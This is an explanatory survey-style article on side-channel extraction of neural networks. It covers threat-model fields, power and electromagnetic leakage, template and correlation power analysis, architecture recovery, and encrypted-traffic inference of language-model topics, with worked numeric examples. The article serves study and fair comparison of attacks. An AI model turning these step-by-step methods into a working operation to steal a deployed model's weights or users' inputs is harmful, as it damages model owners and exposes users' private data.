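# Side-Channel Extraction of Neural Networks: Threat Models and Fair Comparison of Attacks

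## What a neural network can leak, and through which signals

Side-channel extraction is the recovery of a neural network's secrets from signals that a computer gives off while running the network. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", through many multiplications and additions. Training on examples sets the numbers used in these operations, and the owner usually wants to keep them private. Some owners sell access to the network over the internet, while others ship it inside a camera, a drone or a car, where the buyer can hold the chip but has no interface for reading the numbers out. In both cases, the computation's running time, power use and memory traffic can vary with what the machine is calculating.

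Side-channel techniques come from cryptography. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) traces them to attacks in the 1990s that recovered secret keys from smart cards and other small devices. Around 2018, several research groups began using them against neural networks. A separate line of work reconstructs a model from its ordinary outputs, without side-channel signals. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2022) traces that work back to 2005.

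### What a network computes

The basic unit is the artificial neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight, and adds up the products. It then adds one more number, the bias, and passes the total through a fixed activation function. A common choice is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive total as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. A neuron with two inputs, a and b, might compute

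y = ReLU(3a − 2b + 1)

The neuron has weights 3 and −2 and bias 1. With a = 5 and b = 2, the total is 12, so y is 12. With a = 1 and b = 4, the total is −4, so y is 0 and the neuron is inactive.

A layer is a group of neurons that operate in parallel, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. A convolutional layer, common in image recognition, slides a small grid of weights (a filter) across the image and uses the same weights at each position. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest score. Computers usually carry out a whole layer as one or more matrix multiplications, with the weights in one matrix and the inputs in another.

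### What may be secret

*SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on neural networks, lists three things an attacker might want from a deployed model: its architecture, its parameters and the inputs people give it.

*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) defines a network's architecture as the number of layers, their types, the connections between them, their sizes (the number of neurons in a fully connected layer, or the number and size of filters in a convolutional one) and the activation functions. These are hyperparameters, which the designer chooses and training does not change. Hyperparameters also include settings of the training process, such as the learning rate, which an attacker can target separately.

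Parameters are the weights and biases. They are the product of the training data, computing time and expertise that the owner paid for. An attacker normally needs the architecture before extracting them, because it determines how many weights exist and which inputs each one multiplies. Every attack on parameters in the survey by Horváth and colleagues either extracted the architecture first or assumed that the attacker already had it.

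Leaking a network's inputs or outputs harms the user rather than the model's owner. A medical scan or a question typed to a chatbot can be sensitive even when the model is public. Knowing the model also helps an attacker recover its inputs. In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) recovered each input to a known network from a single measurement. A stolen model can also expose people who never used it. Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* that some attacks test whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the model was trained on patients with one disease, a positive result reveals that person's diagnosis.

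### Signals and observers

Joud and colleagues explain where the extra signals come from by distinguishing a model as an abstract algorithm from its implementations. The abstract algorithm is only a rule for turning inputs into outputs. The same rule can run on a microcontroller, a desktop processor or a reconfigurable chip (an FPGA) with nearly the same answers, but each implementation has its own pattern of power use and timing.

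A side channel is a signal that an implementation of a neural network gives off unintentionally: power consumption, electromagnetic emissions, the state of a shared cache, or elapsed time. A trace is one recording of the signal during a run of the model. A query is one input sent to the model, together with the model's answer. Answers are not a side channel, because the service returns them intentionally. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) says that commercial prediction services typically charge by the query and show customers neither the architecture nor the parameters.

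Most side-channel attackers are passive: they record the device as it runs normally, though they may send it thousands of queries. Active attackers interfere with the device, for example by injecting faults, manipulating the clock or supply voltage, or applying heat. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026), interference can expose states that are otherwise out of reach but is easier to detect. Horváth and colleagues reserve the term side-channel analysis for passive attacks and treat fault attacks as a different family. The two kinds of attack also differ in power. *SNIFF* (2020), a study of extraction through faults, reports that for many networks an attacker who has only fault-free outputs cannot copy both the architecture and weights exactly. Results from fault attacks are therefore useful for comparison with passive attacks, but they are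 a poor substitute for results obtained passively.

Observers differ mainly in where they stand:

- Someone who measures the device holds a probe near the chip or taps its power supply. Batina and colleagues did this to small microcontrollers and recovered activation functions, the numbers of layers and neurons, and weights.
- Someone who shares the hardware runs a program on the same physical machine as the victim, typically in a rented cloud, and watches how the victim's work disturbs the cache, a small fast memory that both programs use.
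- Someone who times the model over a network is far from the machine and has only delays to go on, or, when eavesdropping on other people's traffic, the timing and size of encrypted packets.
- Someone who sees only the answers has an ordinary customer's account and whatever the service returns.

### One neuron, four views

Suppose a simple processor computes the earlier neuron, y = ReLU(3a − 2b + 1), with a = 5 and b = 2, adding one term at a time in 8-bit integers. The running totals are called partial sums.

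| Step | Partial sum | Stored bits | Number of 1 bits | Bits that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 00000000 | 0 | – |
| Add 3a | 15 | 00001111 | 4 | 4 |
| Subtract 2b | 11 | 00001011 | 3 | 1 |
| Add 1 | 12 | 00001100 | 2 | 3 |

The attacker wants the values in the last two columns. Analysts commonly assume that the signal rises with the number of 1 bits in a value (its Hamming weight) or with the number of bits that flip when one value replaces another (the Hamming distance). An attacker who knows that a was 5 can therefore predict the signal for each guess at the first weight. A weight of 2 would give 10, or 00001010, which has two 1 bits, so a clean reading that indicates four rules it out. A weight of 6 would give 30, or 00011110, which also has four. Doubling a positive whole number only shifts its bits to the left, so the attacker cannot tell 3 from 6 at this step with any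 positive value of a. Horváth and colleagues note the same problem on real devices, where several candidate weights can lead to identical predictions of power use. Real networks tend to use floating-point numbers, whose bits are laid out differently, but attackers still target the partial sums.

A program on the same machine can learn the size of the matrix operation, but nothing about those bits. If the model handles eight inputs at once, this neuron multiplies a matrix of 8 rows and 2 columns by one of 2 rows and 1 column, so the attacker learns that there are two inputs and one output. The sizes would be the same with weights other than 3 and −2. A fully connected network does one multiplication per layer, so counting the multiplications gives the number of layers, and their dimensions give the number of neurons. Yan and colleagues used such clues to cut the possible architectures of VGG,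 a well-known image classifier, from more than 10^35 to 16, but this did not reveal any weights.

Total time reveals the least about this neuron, because on most hardware two multiplications and two additions take equally long whatever the numbers are. It reveals more when the implementation takes shortcuts, as in some designs that skip multiplications by zero. With such a design, when a = 1 and b = 4, our neuron outputs 0, so the next layer has less to do and the answer comes back slightly sooner. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack that predicts a model's classifications from such time differences.

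The customer who sees only the answers can recover this neuron exactly with three queries. Setting both inputs to 0 gives y = 1, which is the bias. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives 4, so the weight on a is 3. Setting both to 1 gives 2, so the weight on b is −2. If the customer had instead tried a = 0 and b = 1, the total would have been −1 and ReLU would have returned 0, hiding the weight on b. And if the service reported only whether y was above zero, the formula 6a − 4b + 2 would fit every answer as well as the true one. A real network has thousands of such neurons behind further layers, and the customer never sees their individual outputs.

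### Three goals of extraction

The criterion for a successful extraction depends on why the attacker wants the copy. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defines three goals that later work has largely adopted. Task accuracy is how often the copy's answers are correct. Fidelity is how often the copy gives the same answers as the original, including its mistakes. Functional equivalence means that the two produce the same output for every possible input.

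Fidelity measures how often a copy agrees with the original model, so it can differ from accuracy. Suppose a model labels 100 photographs as cat or dog and gets 90 right. A copy that also gets 90 right has the same accuracy, but if its ten mistakes fall on different photographs, the two models disagree on 20 and fidelity is only 80%. A copy that labels all 100 correctly would have a fidelity of 90%. High fidelity is hard to reach by training a substitute model. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which an attacker with all the training data and hyperparameters reached at most 93.4%.

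Functional equivalence is stricter still, but it doesn't require a literal copy. Suppose the next layer multiplies our neuron's output by 4. If we double the neuron's weights and bias, giving ReLU(6a − 4b + 2), and halve the 4 to 2, every output of the network stays the same. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, also leaves the outputs unchanged. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that inputs and outputs alone can at best identify a family of interchangeable networks that includes the original. They also prove that checking two networks for equivalence is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known, even with both sets of weights. In practice, a claim of functional equivalence has to mean near-identical outputs on almost all inputs.

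Many attackers don't need an exact copy. A thief who wants a working classifier without paying to develop one gains nothing by reproducing the original's errors, which is why Jagielski and colleagues rank task accuracy as the easiest goal. Fidelity to the original matters more to someone planning a second attack, such as using the copy to find inputs that fool the original. An easier goal can require far fewer measurements. In noise-free simulations of power measurements, Qaiss and colleagues needed 5,000 traces to obtain a copy of an eight-layer image classifier that performed as well as the original, whereas recovering exact weights could take more than 150,000 traces even for simple networks. Attacks are easier without noise, so these figures are better evidence of the gap between the goals than of how many traces an attack on a real device would need.

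Text-only services push attackers the same way. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested six methods that train a smaller language model on a larger one's responses. Such methods can reproduce valuable abilities without recovering any parameters. The ranking of the six changed with the measure, so an attack that copies ability well may copy behaviour only moderately well.

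### What "95% recovered" can mean

Published attacks report their success in percentages, but the same percentage can describe very different losses. If an attacker identifies 95% of the layer types in a 20-layer network, one layer is wrong and every weight is still secret. If an attacker recovers 95% of the weight bits in a network with 16-bit weights, and the errors are scattered at random, only about 44% of the weights are entirely correct. The percentage may also cover only a small part of the model. Qaiss and colleagues found that earlier side-channel attacks had recovered only a small number of weights, mostly from the first layers of small networks. An attacker may also be able to match 95% of the original's predictions without recovering any of its weights.

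For attacks on users, the figure can refer to conversations. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to spot questions about the legality of money laundering in encrypted traffic from 28 language models. For 17 of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) and recall (the share of conversations on the topic that are flagged). The paper then projected the results to more realistic traffic, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the target topic. An eavesdropper could still avoid false alarms on 17 models, but would catch only 5 to 20% of the target conversations. That is still alarming for the people caught, but the attack leaks no part of the model itself.

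Papers also use different names for the same measure. In their 2022 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues found fidelity called extraction accuracy, label prediction match, similarity, agreement and approximation accuracy. Shared terms alone would not make results comparable, because attackers start with different knowledge and access. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers through queries and judged that only a small fraction of the attacks can be compared with one another. They excluded side-channel attacks, partly because those attackers' capabilities are not straightforwardly comparable with those of attackers who can only send queries.

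## The assumptions that make up a threat model

A threat model states what an attacker wants, can observe, can control and already knows. Papers often shorten it to a single label. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, a black-box attacker knows nothing about its internals, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. The labels change meaning from paper to paper. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) calls its attack black-box, although the attacker knows the architecture and records electromagnetic traces. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) counts partial knowledge of the model as grey-box. *Model Reverse Engineering Threats for Neural Network Hardware* (Potluri and Koushanfar, 2024) uses grey-box for any attacker who learns something about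 the model's internals beyond its outputs, which would include every side-channel attacker.

### Ten fields

A longer description avoids the confusion. Ten fields cover most of what published attacks assume:

- Goal: the architecture, the weights, the inputs or a working copy, and how exact the result has to be.
- Access: physical (within reach of the device) or logical (an account, or a program on the same machine).
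- Signal: what the attacker records, and how finely.
- Inputs: unknown to the attacker, known, or chosen.
- Outputs: nothing, a hard label (only the chosen class) or a soft label (the model's scores as well).
- Prior knowledge of the architecture, the software and the chip.
- Profiling device: a similar device that the attacker controls and can study beforehand.
- Training data: the original data, similar data or none.
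- Observations: how many traces or queries the attacker can collect.
- Defences: what the owner has done to weaken the signal or restrict the answers.

Access and signal need separate entries because the same signal can arrive by different routes. Measuring power normally requires a probe, but Méndez Real and Salvador point out that some devices contain power sensors that software can read, so a program can measure power remotely. The route affects the resolution of the measurements. Qaiss and colleagues note that power readings from performance counters built into the processor have revealed architectures but may be too coarse to recover weights. Resolution also matters on chips that process many weights at once. According to *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026), the attacker must either predict all those weights together or use a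 local probe that isolates a single processing unit.

The number of observations an attacker can make depends partly on the attacker's goal. Weights stay the same between runs, so an attacker can record the device thousands of times and combine the traces. An attacker who wants the inputs can usually record each one only once. Horváth and colleagues give the example of a surveillance camera, which never films exactly the same frame twice.

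Prior knowledge is the easiest field to overlook, because it can be built into the list of possibilities that the attacker tries. Every architecture attack in the survey by Horváth and colleagues assumes a common design. The attackers typically consider four activation functions and square filters that move one or two pixels at a time. To test a filter outside that list, Horváth and colleagues recorded a 1-by-4 filter and a 2-by-2 filter on a commercial chip. The traces looked almost the same except for a slight difference in timing, so an attacker who expected only square filters could easily have mistaken the 1-by-4 filter for the 2-by-2 one. Attacks on weights have similar limits. Qaiss and colleagues followed earlier work in trying only values between about −5 and 5.

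Some experiments give the attacker part of what the attack is meant to recover. *Double Strike* (2026) attacked seven weights in each first-layer neuron and assumed that the attacker already knew all the weights before each one. This is reasonable for testing whether the signal leaks, but it removes the risk that an error in one weight causes an error in the next. The experiment is also a useful example for the last field, because its target had a countermeasure called MACPruning. In 2021, Méndez Real and Salvador knew of no attack on a network with side-channel protection.

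### The scheme of Horváth and colleagues

For physical attacks, Horváth and colleagues divide the assumptions into generic capabilities, which they attribute to every attacker, and extra knowledge that depends on the attacker's goal. An attack may need only some of the knowledge listed for its goal.

| Code | Applies to | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Every goal | Physical proximity to a device without countermeasures |
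| G2 | Every goal | The ability to collect and analyse power and electromagnetic traces |
| G3 | Every goal | A profiling device identical to the target |
| I1 | Recovering inputs | The dimensions of the input |
| I2 | Recovering inputs | The architecture |
| I3 | Recovering inputs | The parameters |
| A1 | Recovering the architecture | The dimensions and values of the input |
| P1 | Recovering parameters | The dimensions and values of the input |
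| P2 | Recovering parameters | The architecture |
| P3 | Recovering parameters | The hardware design of the device |

Their table lists 27 published attacks. Of the eleven that recover parameters, four extract the architecture first and seven assume it is known. All eleven also need the exact input values, but only two need the hardware design. The twelve attacks that recover only the architecture assume less. Seven of them assume known inputs, and five assume no extra knowledge.

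Two of the five attacks that recover inputs need the model's parameters. An attacker with a more modest goal can do without them. Horváth and colleagues set out to identify only which handwritten digit a network was processing, not to reconstruct the image. They were right 88.6% of the time without using the network's architecture or parameters. But they trained their classifier on labelled traces from the same setup, so their attack requires a chance to study the device beforehand instead of knowledge of the model.

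The scheme has no entry for visible outputs, training data or the number of traces. That matters little in a survey of physical attacks, but it means the codes can't describe a customer who only sends queries. G3 is also less generic than its name suggests, since many attacks work without a profiling device.

### Profiled and non-profiled attacks

Profiling means learning a device's leakage beforehand on a similar device that the attacker controls. *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (Coqueret and Sentieys, 2023) calls this an open device. It gives the attacker traces together with the true values behind them. In the profiling phase, the attacker uses these pairs to build a statistical description of the signal for each kind of value. In the exploitation phase, the attacker records traces from the victim's device and looks for the secret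 that best fits the description.

Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026), in *Guess My Weight*, used this method to recover one weight of a small network on a microcontroller. They first ran 500 networks with random weights on the chip and recorded 100 traces of each. From these 50,000 traces they built templates. A template gives the average signal, and the spread around it, for multiplication results with a particular number of 1 bits. To test a candidate weight w on the victim, they multiplied it by each known input, looked up the template for the result and computed

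score(w) = Σ log p(tᵢ | cᵢ(w))

Here tᵢ is the relevant part of the i-th trace, cᵢ(w) is the class of result that w predicts for that trace, and p is the probability of the measurement under that class's template. The attack picks the candidate with the highest score. With 171 traces from the victim, it found all 32 bits of the weight 99% of the time, and with 263 it always succeeded.

The small number of victim traces depends on the 50,000 profiling traces collected first. Fillo and colleagues also used the same physical board for both phases, reprogramming it in between. A real attacker would profile one chip and attack another. Two chips of the same type can differ slightly, and this experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy the attacker would lose as a result.

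A non-profiled attack replaces the learned description with a leakage model, an assumed rule (such as the Hamming-weight rule) that links the values being processed to the measured signal. In correlation power analysis (CPA), the attacker uses this model to predict the leakage for every candidate value and chooses the one whose predictions correlate best with the traces. An attacker can also sort the traces into groups and work out what separates them, as Coqueret and colleagues did to tell whether a ReLU neuron was active. They regard access to an open device as a restrictive assumption, and their attacker does not have it. Without profiling, the attacker relies on a rule that may fit the hardware badly.

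Profiling doesn't always require hardware. The traffic classifiers in *Whisper Leak* were also profiles, because they were trained on encrypted conversations whose topics were already known.

### Known and chosen inputs

An attacker who wants to recover a network's weights has to know its exact inputs but doesn't have to choose them. An attacker who can read the images a device processes has known inputs, while one who can feed it any image has chosen inputs. Known inputs are the weaker assumption because an attacker who chooses an input also knows it.

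Choosing the inputs, rather than only knowing them, can greatly reduce the number of candidates an attacker must test. In *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), a study of electromagnetic leakage from graphics processors (GPUs), each stored result depended on four 8-bit weights. An attacker who only knew the inputs would have to test all 2³² (about 4.3 billion) combinations of the four weights. The researchers set three of the four inputs to zero so that only one weight affected the result, which left 256 candidates for each weight, or 1,024 for all four.

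However, an attacker who chooses the product's inputs may not control the numbers that the model multiplies. A language model converts each piece of text into a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, before the first multiplication. The user can choose the words but can't set individual numbers in the embedding to zero. *Kraken* suggests that setting them to zero might take something as elaborate as injecting faults with a laser.

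Being able to choose the model's inputs also helps an attacker less if the inputs are poorly chosen. In the simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, images of the kind the network was built for exposed its deeper weights better than random pixels did. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing what sort of data the model handles, even without any of the training data.

### When one threat model is weaker than another

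One threat model is strictly weaker than another if its attacker is no stronger in any field and weaker in at least one. Only attackers with the same goal can be compared, and an attacker who faces more defences counts as weaker. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), an analysis of an AI agent's security, similarly scores attackers from 0 to 1 on five capabilities and ranks one at or below another only if none of its scores is higher. An attack available to the weaker attacker is therefore also available to the stronger one.

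Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, make the test more precise for information about a model. One piece of information dominates another if an attacker can efficiently compute the second from the first. Their framework concerns inputs that fool classifiers, but the same logic applies to model extraction. Soft labels dominate hard labels, because the class with the highest score is the hard label. Similarly, an exact architecture dominates a list of possible ones.

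This ordering ranks attackers by what they could do, and the performance of published methods doesn't always follow it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023) compared several ways of fooling an image classifier. A method that used only hard labels mostly beat the paper's own method, which also used the score of the top class. An attacker who sees the score is still at least as strong, since they can ignore it and run the hard-label method. Researchers had not yet found a good use for the extra information.

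Many pairs of threat models can't be ranked by strength, because each attacker can do something the other can't. For example, suppose a drone steers by an image classifier and never displays the result. Someone who steals the drone can measure its chip but can't see the classifier's outputs. A customer who queries the same classifier online receives soft labels but can't get near the machine that runs it. The thief has better access and a better side-channel signal, while the customer has better outputs.

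Two attackers can be impossible to rank by strength even when both hold the device. Fillo et al. and Coqueret et al. both assume physical access to a microcontroller, a known architecture and chosen inputs. Fillo et al.'s attacker also has a programmable device of the same type but doesn't use the model's outputs, while Coqueret et al.'s attacker has no such device but receives hard labels.

For the same reason, a paper that calls its attacker weaker may be right about only one field. Part of *Kraken* concerns an antenna that picks up a GPU's emissions from as far as a metre away, through glass. *Kraken* describes this attacker as weaker than those in all existing work, which needed a probe close to the chip. That is true of access, but the attacker also knows the architecture in advance and targets a public language model to which a developer has added a small set of private weights. The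 attack by Batina and colleagues, which section one described, needed a nearby probe but recovered the architecture itself, so neither threat model is strictly weaker than the other.

### The four observers, field by field

The following table applies the ten fields to the four observers. The entries are typical cases, and individual attacks depart from them.

| Field | Measures the device | Shares the hardware | Times it over a network | Sees only the answers |
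|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Weights, architecture or inputs | Mostly architecture | Mostly users' inputs or the model's decisions | A copy that performs or behaves like the original |
| Access | Within reach of the chip, or close by | A program on the same machine | A connection, or a view of others' traffic | An ordinary account |
| Signal | Power or emissions, sometimes fine enough for single operations | Cache activity, fine enough for the sizes of matrix operations | Delays and packet sizes | None |
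| Inputs | Known or chosen, unless they are the target | Often unknown | Chosen by a customer, unknown to an eavesdropper | Chosen |
| Outputs | Often not needed | Often not needed | Readable by a customer, encrypted for an eavesdropper | Hard or soft labels |
| Prior knowledge | The architecture, when the goal is weights | The software that multiplies the matrices | Which service is running | The task, sometimes the architecture |
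| Profiling device | Needed for some attacks | Sometimes a copy of the software | Sometimes an account for practice | None |
| Training data | Not needed for weights | Not needed | Not needed | Often similar data |
| Observations | One per private input, hundreds to millions for weights | The runs that happen while the program is present | The requests sent or overheard | As many as price and rate limits allow |
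| Defences | Usually none | Usually none | Usually none | Often rate limits or shortened answers |

### Phones and cameras, rented machines, public services

The buyer of a phone or camera can open it and run it for weeks, and Qaiss and colleagues consider unrestricted physical access realistic for such devices. Horváth and colleagues imagine an attacker who doesn't own the device, a hospital employee who fits a probe to a portable ultrasound machine. How close a probe can get depends on the product. The small GPU computer in *Kraken* has exposed silicon, but on a consumer graphics card the attacker would have to remove the heat sink and then keep the chip from overheating.

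The remaining assumptions are harder to meet. An attacker can buy a second camera with the same chip but may have no way to load chosen weights onto it, and the method of Fillo and colleagues depends on knowing the weight during profiling. A development board with the same chip may solve that problem. Exact inputs are also hard to obtain, because an attacker who holds a photograph in front of the lens still doesn't know the precise numbers that reach the first layer. Laboratory boards also help the attacker in ways that a threat model may not mention. The firmware that Fillo and colleagues used sent an electrical signal just before the network started, so that every recording began at the right moment. Manufacturers have no reason to include such a signal in a commercial camera.

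In a rented cloud, the critical assumption is co-location, meaning that the attacker's code runs on the same physical machine as the victim's model. Potluri and Koushanfar list shared cloud GPUs as a potential weakness. Whether the attacker shares a machine with the intended victim depends on how the provider assigns machines, and a victim can prevent sharing by renting a whole machine. An attacker who does share the machine would normally not see the model's inputs or outputs unless the model also serves the public. A tenant cannot attach probes to the machine, but the provider could, and Horváth and colleagues count the provider among the possible attackers.

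Any customer of a public service can choose the inputs they send. Assuming that the attacker sees complete soft labels is more generous to the attacker. Suya and colleagues report that real services often return scores for only the few most likely classes, and that a face-recognition tool may return only "match" or "no match". Coqueret and Sentieys point out that a developer can withhold the scores. The original training data is usually private, though Suya and colleagues expect that attackers can often gather plenty of roughly similar data from the internet.

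Fees, rate limits and the fear of arousing suspicion restrict how many queries an attacker makes. These restrictions largely disappear when the owner ships the model to run on the customer's computer inside a secure enclave (a protected part of the processor that hides the parameters). Suya and colleagues use this as their example of unlimited queries. The customer also has physical access to the machine and can measure it with a probe.

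## Power and electromagnetic measurements

An attacker who can get a probe near a chip has two closely related signals to record. A chip draws more current when more of its transistors switch, and changes in the current alter the magnetic field around the chip and its power cable. Power measurements normally cover the whole chip, while a small electromagnetic probe can favour one part of it. The analysis is otherwise much the same. (The next section covers power sensors that software can read.)

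A chip's power draw and electromagnetic emissions depend strongly on the kind of operation it performs and much less on the numbers it processes. Attackers can therefore sometimes read a network's architecture from a single trace, but they usually need thousands or millions of traces to recover its weights.

### Reading the architecture from a trace

Simple power analysis means interpreting one trace, or a few, directly, sometimes just by looking at a plot. Batina and colleagues used it on an 8-bit microcontroller that carries out one multiplication at a time. Multiplications and activation functions looked so different in the recording that the researchers could count the neurons by eye. They also timed 2,000 runs of each activation function, with these results in microseconds:

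| Activation function | Shortest | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Tanh | 52 | 185 | 211 |
| Sigmoid | 152 | 189 | 222 |
| Softmax | 724 | 814 | 877 |

ReLU and softmax are immediately recognizable. Tanh and sigmoid take similar times on average, but their times vary differently with the input, and the pattern for tanh is more symmetrical between positive and negative values.

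Boundaries between layers were harder to see, because every layer in these networks consists of the same two operations. To find which layer a neuron belonged to, Batina and colleagues tried to recover its weights twice, once assuming that it received the same inputs as the neurons before it and once assuming that it received those neurons' outputs. The correct assumption matched the traces better.

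Counting by eye often fails on FPGAs and GPUs because they run too many operations in parallel. Horváth and colleagues describe the usual alternative, which is to match the trace to known designs. The attacker trains a classifier on traces of many common networks, then uses it to find the design that best fits the victim's trace. This is reasonable because many owners use a common design, but the classifier can't identify a design it wasn't trained on.

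### Why two filters can look alike

Attackers can also match a single layer. The trace of a convolutional layer depends mainly on how much work the layer does. Suppose a filter of height kₕ and width k_w slides over an image of height iₕ and width i_w, moving s pixels at a time. Horváth and colleagues give the number of positions at which the chip applies the filter, which they call the number of convolutions, as

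C = (i_w − k_w + 1)/s × (iₕ − kₕ + 1)/s

If either fraction isn't a whole number, round it up. The number of multiplications is then

M = kₕ × k_w × C

An attacker who measured C and M exactly could divide M by C to get the filter's area, but would still not know its shape. On a 28-by-28 image with s = 1, a 3-by-4 filter and a 4-by-3 filter both need 25 × 26 = 650 convolutions and 7,800 multiplications. Other pairs differ slightly. On a 224-by-224 image, a 2-by-2 filter needs 49,729 convolutions and a 1-by-4 filter needs 49,504, a difference of less than half a percent. That is why the traces of these two filters, described in section two, looked almost the same.

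Horváth and colleagues also recorded traces for 3-by-4 and 4-by-3 filters. Both filters require the same amount of work, but their traces differed enough to tell them apart, so a trace reflects more than the total amount of work. An attacker could use this to recognise non-square filters, but would first have to record reference traces for them.

### Fitting all the layers together

An attacker who can estimate each layer separately and then make the estimates agree doesn't need a list of complete designs. Maia, Xiao and colleagues did this in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), using a three-dollar magnetic sensor held within millimetres of a GPU's power cable. A GPU finishes each step of a network, such as a convolution or an activation function, before it starts the next, and the signal drops sharply in between. Their attacker knows the size of the input but not its values,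 and sees no outputs. One query is enough, but it must contain a batch of images large enough to keep the GPU busy, typically 64 to 96 for large image classifiers.

A classifier trained on signals from 500 other networks labels each moment of the recording with a type of step. Further models estimate the hyperparameters of each layer from the length and strength of its part of the signal. These estimates often contradict one another, so the attack ends with a correction. If xᵢ* is the estimate of hyperparameter i and xᵢ is its corrected value, the attacker looks for the whole numbers that minimise

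Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

while satisfying several constraints. Each layer's output must have the size that the next layer expects, and the first layer must accept the known input. A convolutional layer must not enlarge its input, the width of its filter must be odd, and its sizes must satisfy

output = ⌊(input + 2 × padding − dilation × (filter − 1) − 1) / stride + 1⌋

Padding is a border of extra pixels around the image, and dilation is the spacing between the pixels that the filter reads. The half-brackets mean rounding down.

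Suppose an attack estimates that one layer has an input width of 32, a filter width of 3, and padding, stride and dilation of 1. It also estimates an output width of 31 for this layer and an input width of 32 for the next. The formula gives an output width of 32, so the 31 is inconsistent. Changing it to 32 adds 1 to the sum of squares and satisfies every constraint. Removing the padding would also produce a valid layer, with an output width of 30, but would add 6 (1 for the padding, 1 for the output and 4 for the next layer's input), so the attack chooses 32.

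Maia and colleagues recovered the exact sequence of steps in 40 of 64 test networks. Their models for the hyperparameters of convolutional layers were right 96 to 97% of the time. Most errors involved short or rare steps. The classifier labelled 96.8% of all moments correctly, but its labels for average pooling (a step that shrinks an image by averaging neighbouring values) were right only 37% of the time.

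The attack recovers a network's architecture but not its weights, so Maia and colleagues tested the recovered architectures by training them on the same data as the originals. The copy of a 101-layer network classified 91.9% of test images correctly, against 91.6% for the original. The recovered architecture was therefore good enough, but an attacker without the training data could expect a worse copy.

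The experiment also tested whether profiling carries over from one device to another. A classifier trained on one graphics card labelled about 94.5% of moments correctly on a second card of the same model. When Maia and colleagues tested each of six cards with a classifier trained only on the others, accuracy ranged from 61% to 94% and was highest when the training set contained similar cards.

### Testing one layer at a time

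A classifier trained in advance struggles with layers unlike those in its training data. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by building templates during the attack. It targeted Google's Edge TPU, a commercial chip that runs neural networks in small devices. The researchers ran candidate versions of a layer on the chip, recorded the emissions and kept the version whose trace correlated best with the victim's, then moved on to the next layer. A single layer has far fewer possible configurations than a whole network, which keeps the search manageable, though it takes more computation during the attack.

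Kurian and colleagues' method recovered layer types, filter sizes, numbers of filters, strides, padding and activation functions with 99.91% accuracy. The tests included large image classifiers such as ResNet-50 and Inception V3. The method also recovered the steps that join separate branches of a network, which earlier attacks had not attempted.

The 99.91% figure covers only hyperparameters, since the attack doesn't extract weights. It also depends on the attacker being able to load other models onto the device and even set the target's weights and biases to zero, though the attacker can't see the model's outputs and doesn't know the chip's internal design. Kurian and colleagues used a development board, which lets its owner run any compatible model, but a locked commercial product might not.

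### Recovering weights by correlation

Differences between weights are usually too small to see in a single trace. Correlation power analysis (CPA), which section two introduced, can find them in five steps:

1. Choose a stored value that depends on known inputs and an unknown weight. The usual choice is a neuron's partial sum.
2. For each candidate weight, calculate what the partial sum would have been in every recorded run.
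3. Use a leakage model to turn each partial sum into a predicted signal.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predictions and the measurements.
5. Keep the candidate with the highest correlation and use it to calculate the inputs to the next step.

The appropriate leakage model depends on the hardware. The microcontrollers that Batina and colleagues attacked reset their data wires to zero before each transfer, so the signal follows the Hamming weight of the new value. In many other chips, a new partial sum overwrites the old one in a register (a small store inside the processor), and the signal follows the Hamming distance between the two sums. If the register starts at zero, the two models predict the same signal for the first value.

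The measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation coefficient. If hᵢ is the predicted signal in run i, tᵢ is the measured signal, and h̄ and t̄ are their averages, then

ρ = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

The correlation coefficient ρ is 1 when the measurements rise in exact proportion to the predictions and near 0 when the two are unrelated. Multiplying all the measurements by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change ρ, so the attacker doesn't need to know how strong the signal from each bit is.

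### A worked example

This example uses the neuron from section one, y = ReLU(3a − 2b + 1), with b = 0 so that only the weight on a matters. The attacker records four runs, with a = 1, 2, 3 and 5. The true products are 3, 6, 9 and 15, which have 2, 2, 2 and 4 1 bits in binary, respectively. If there is no noise and each 1 bit adds 5 units to a constant background of 10, the attacker measures 20, 20, 20 and 30.

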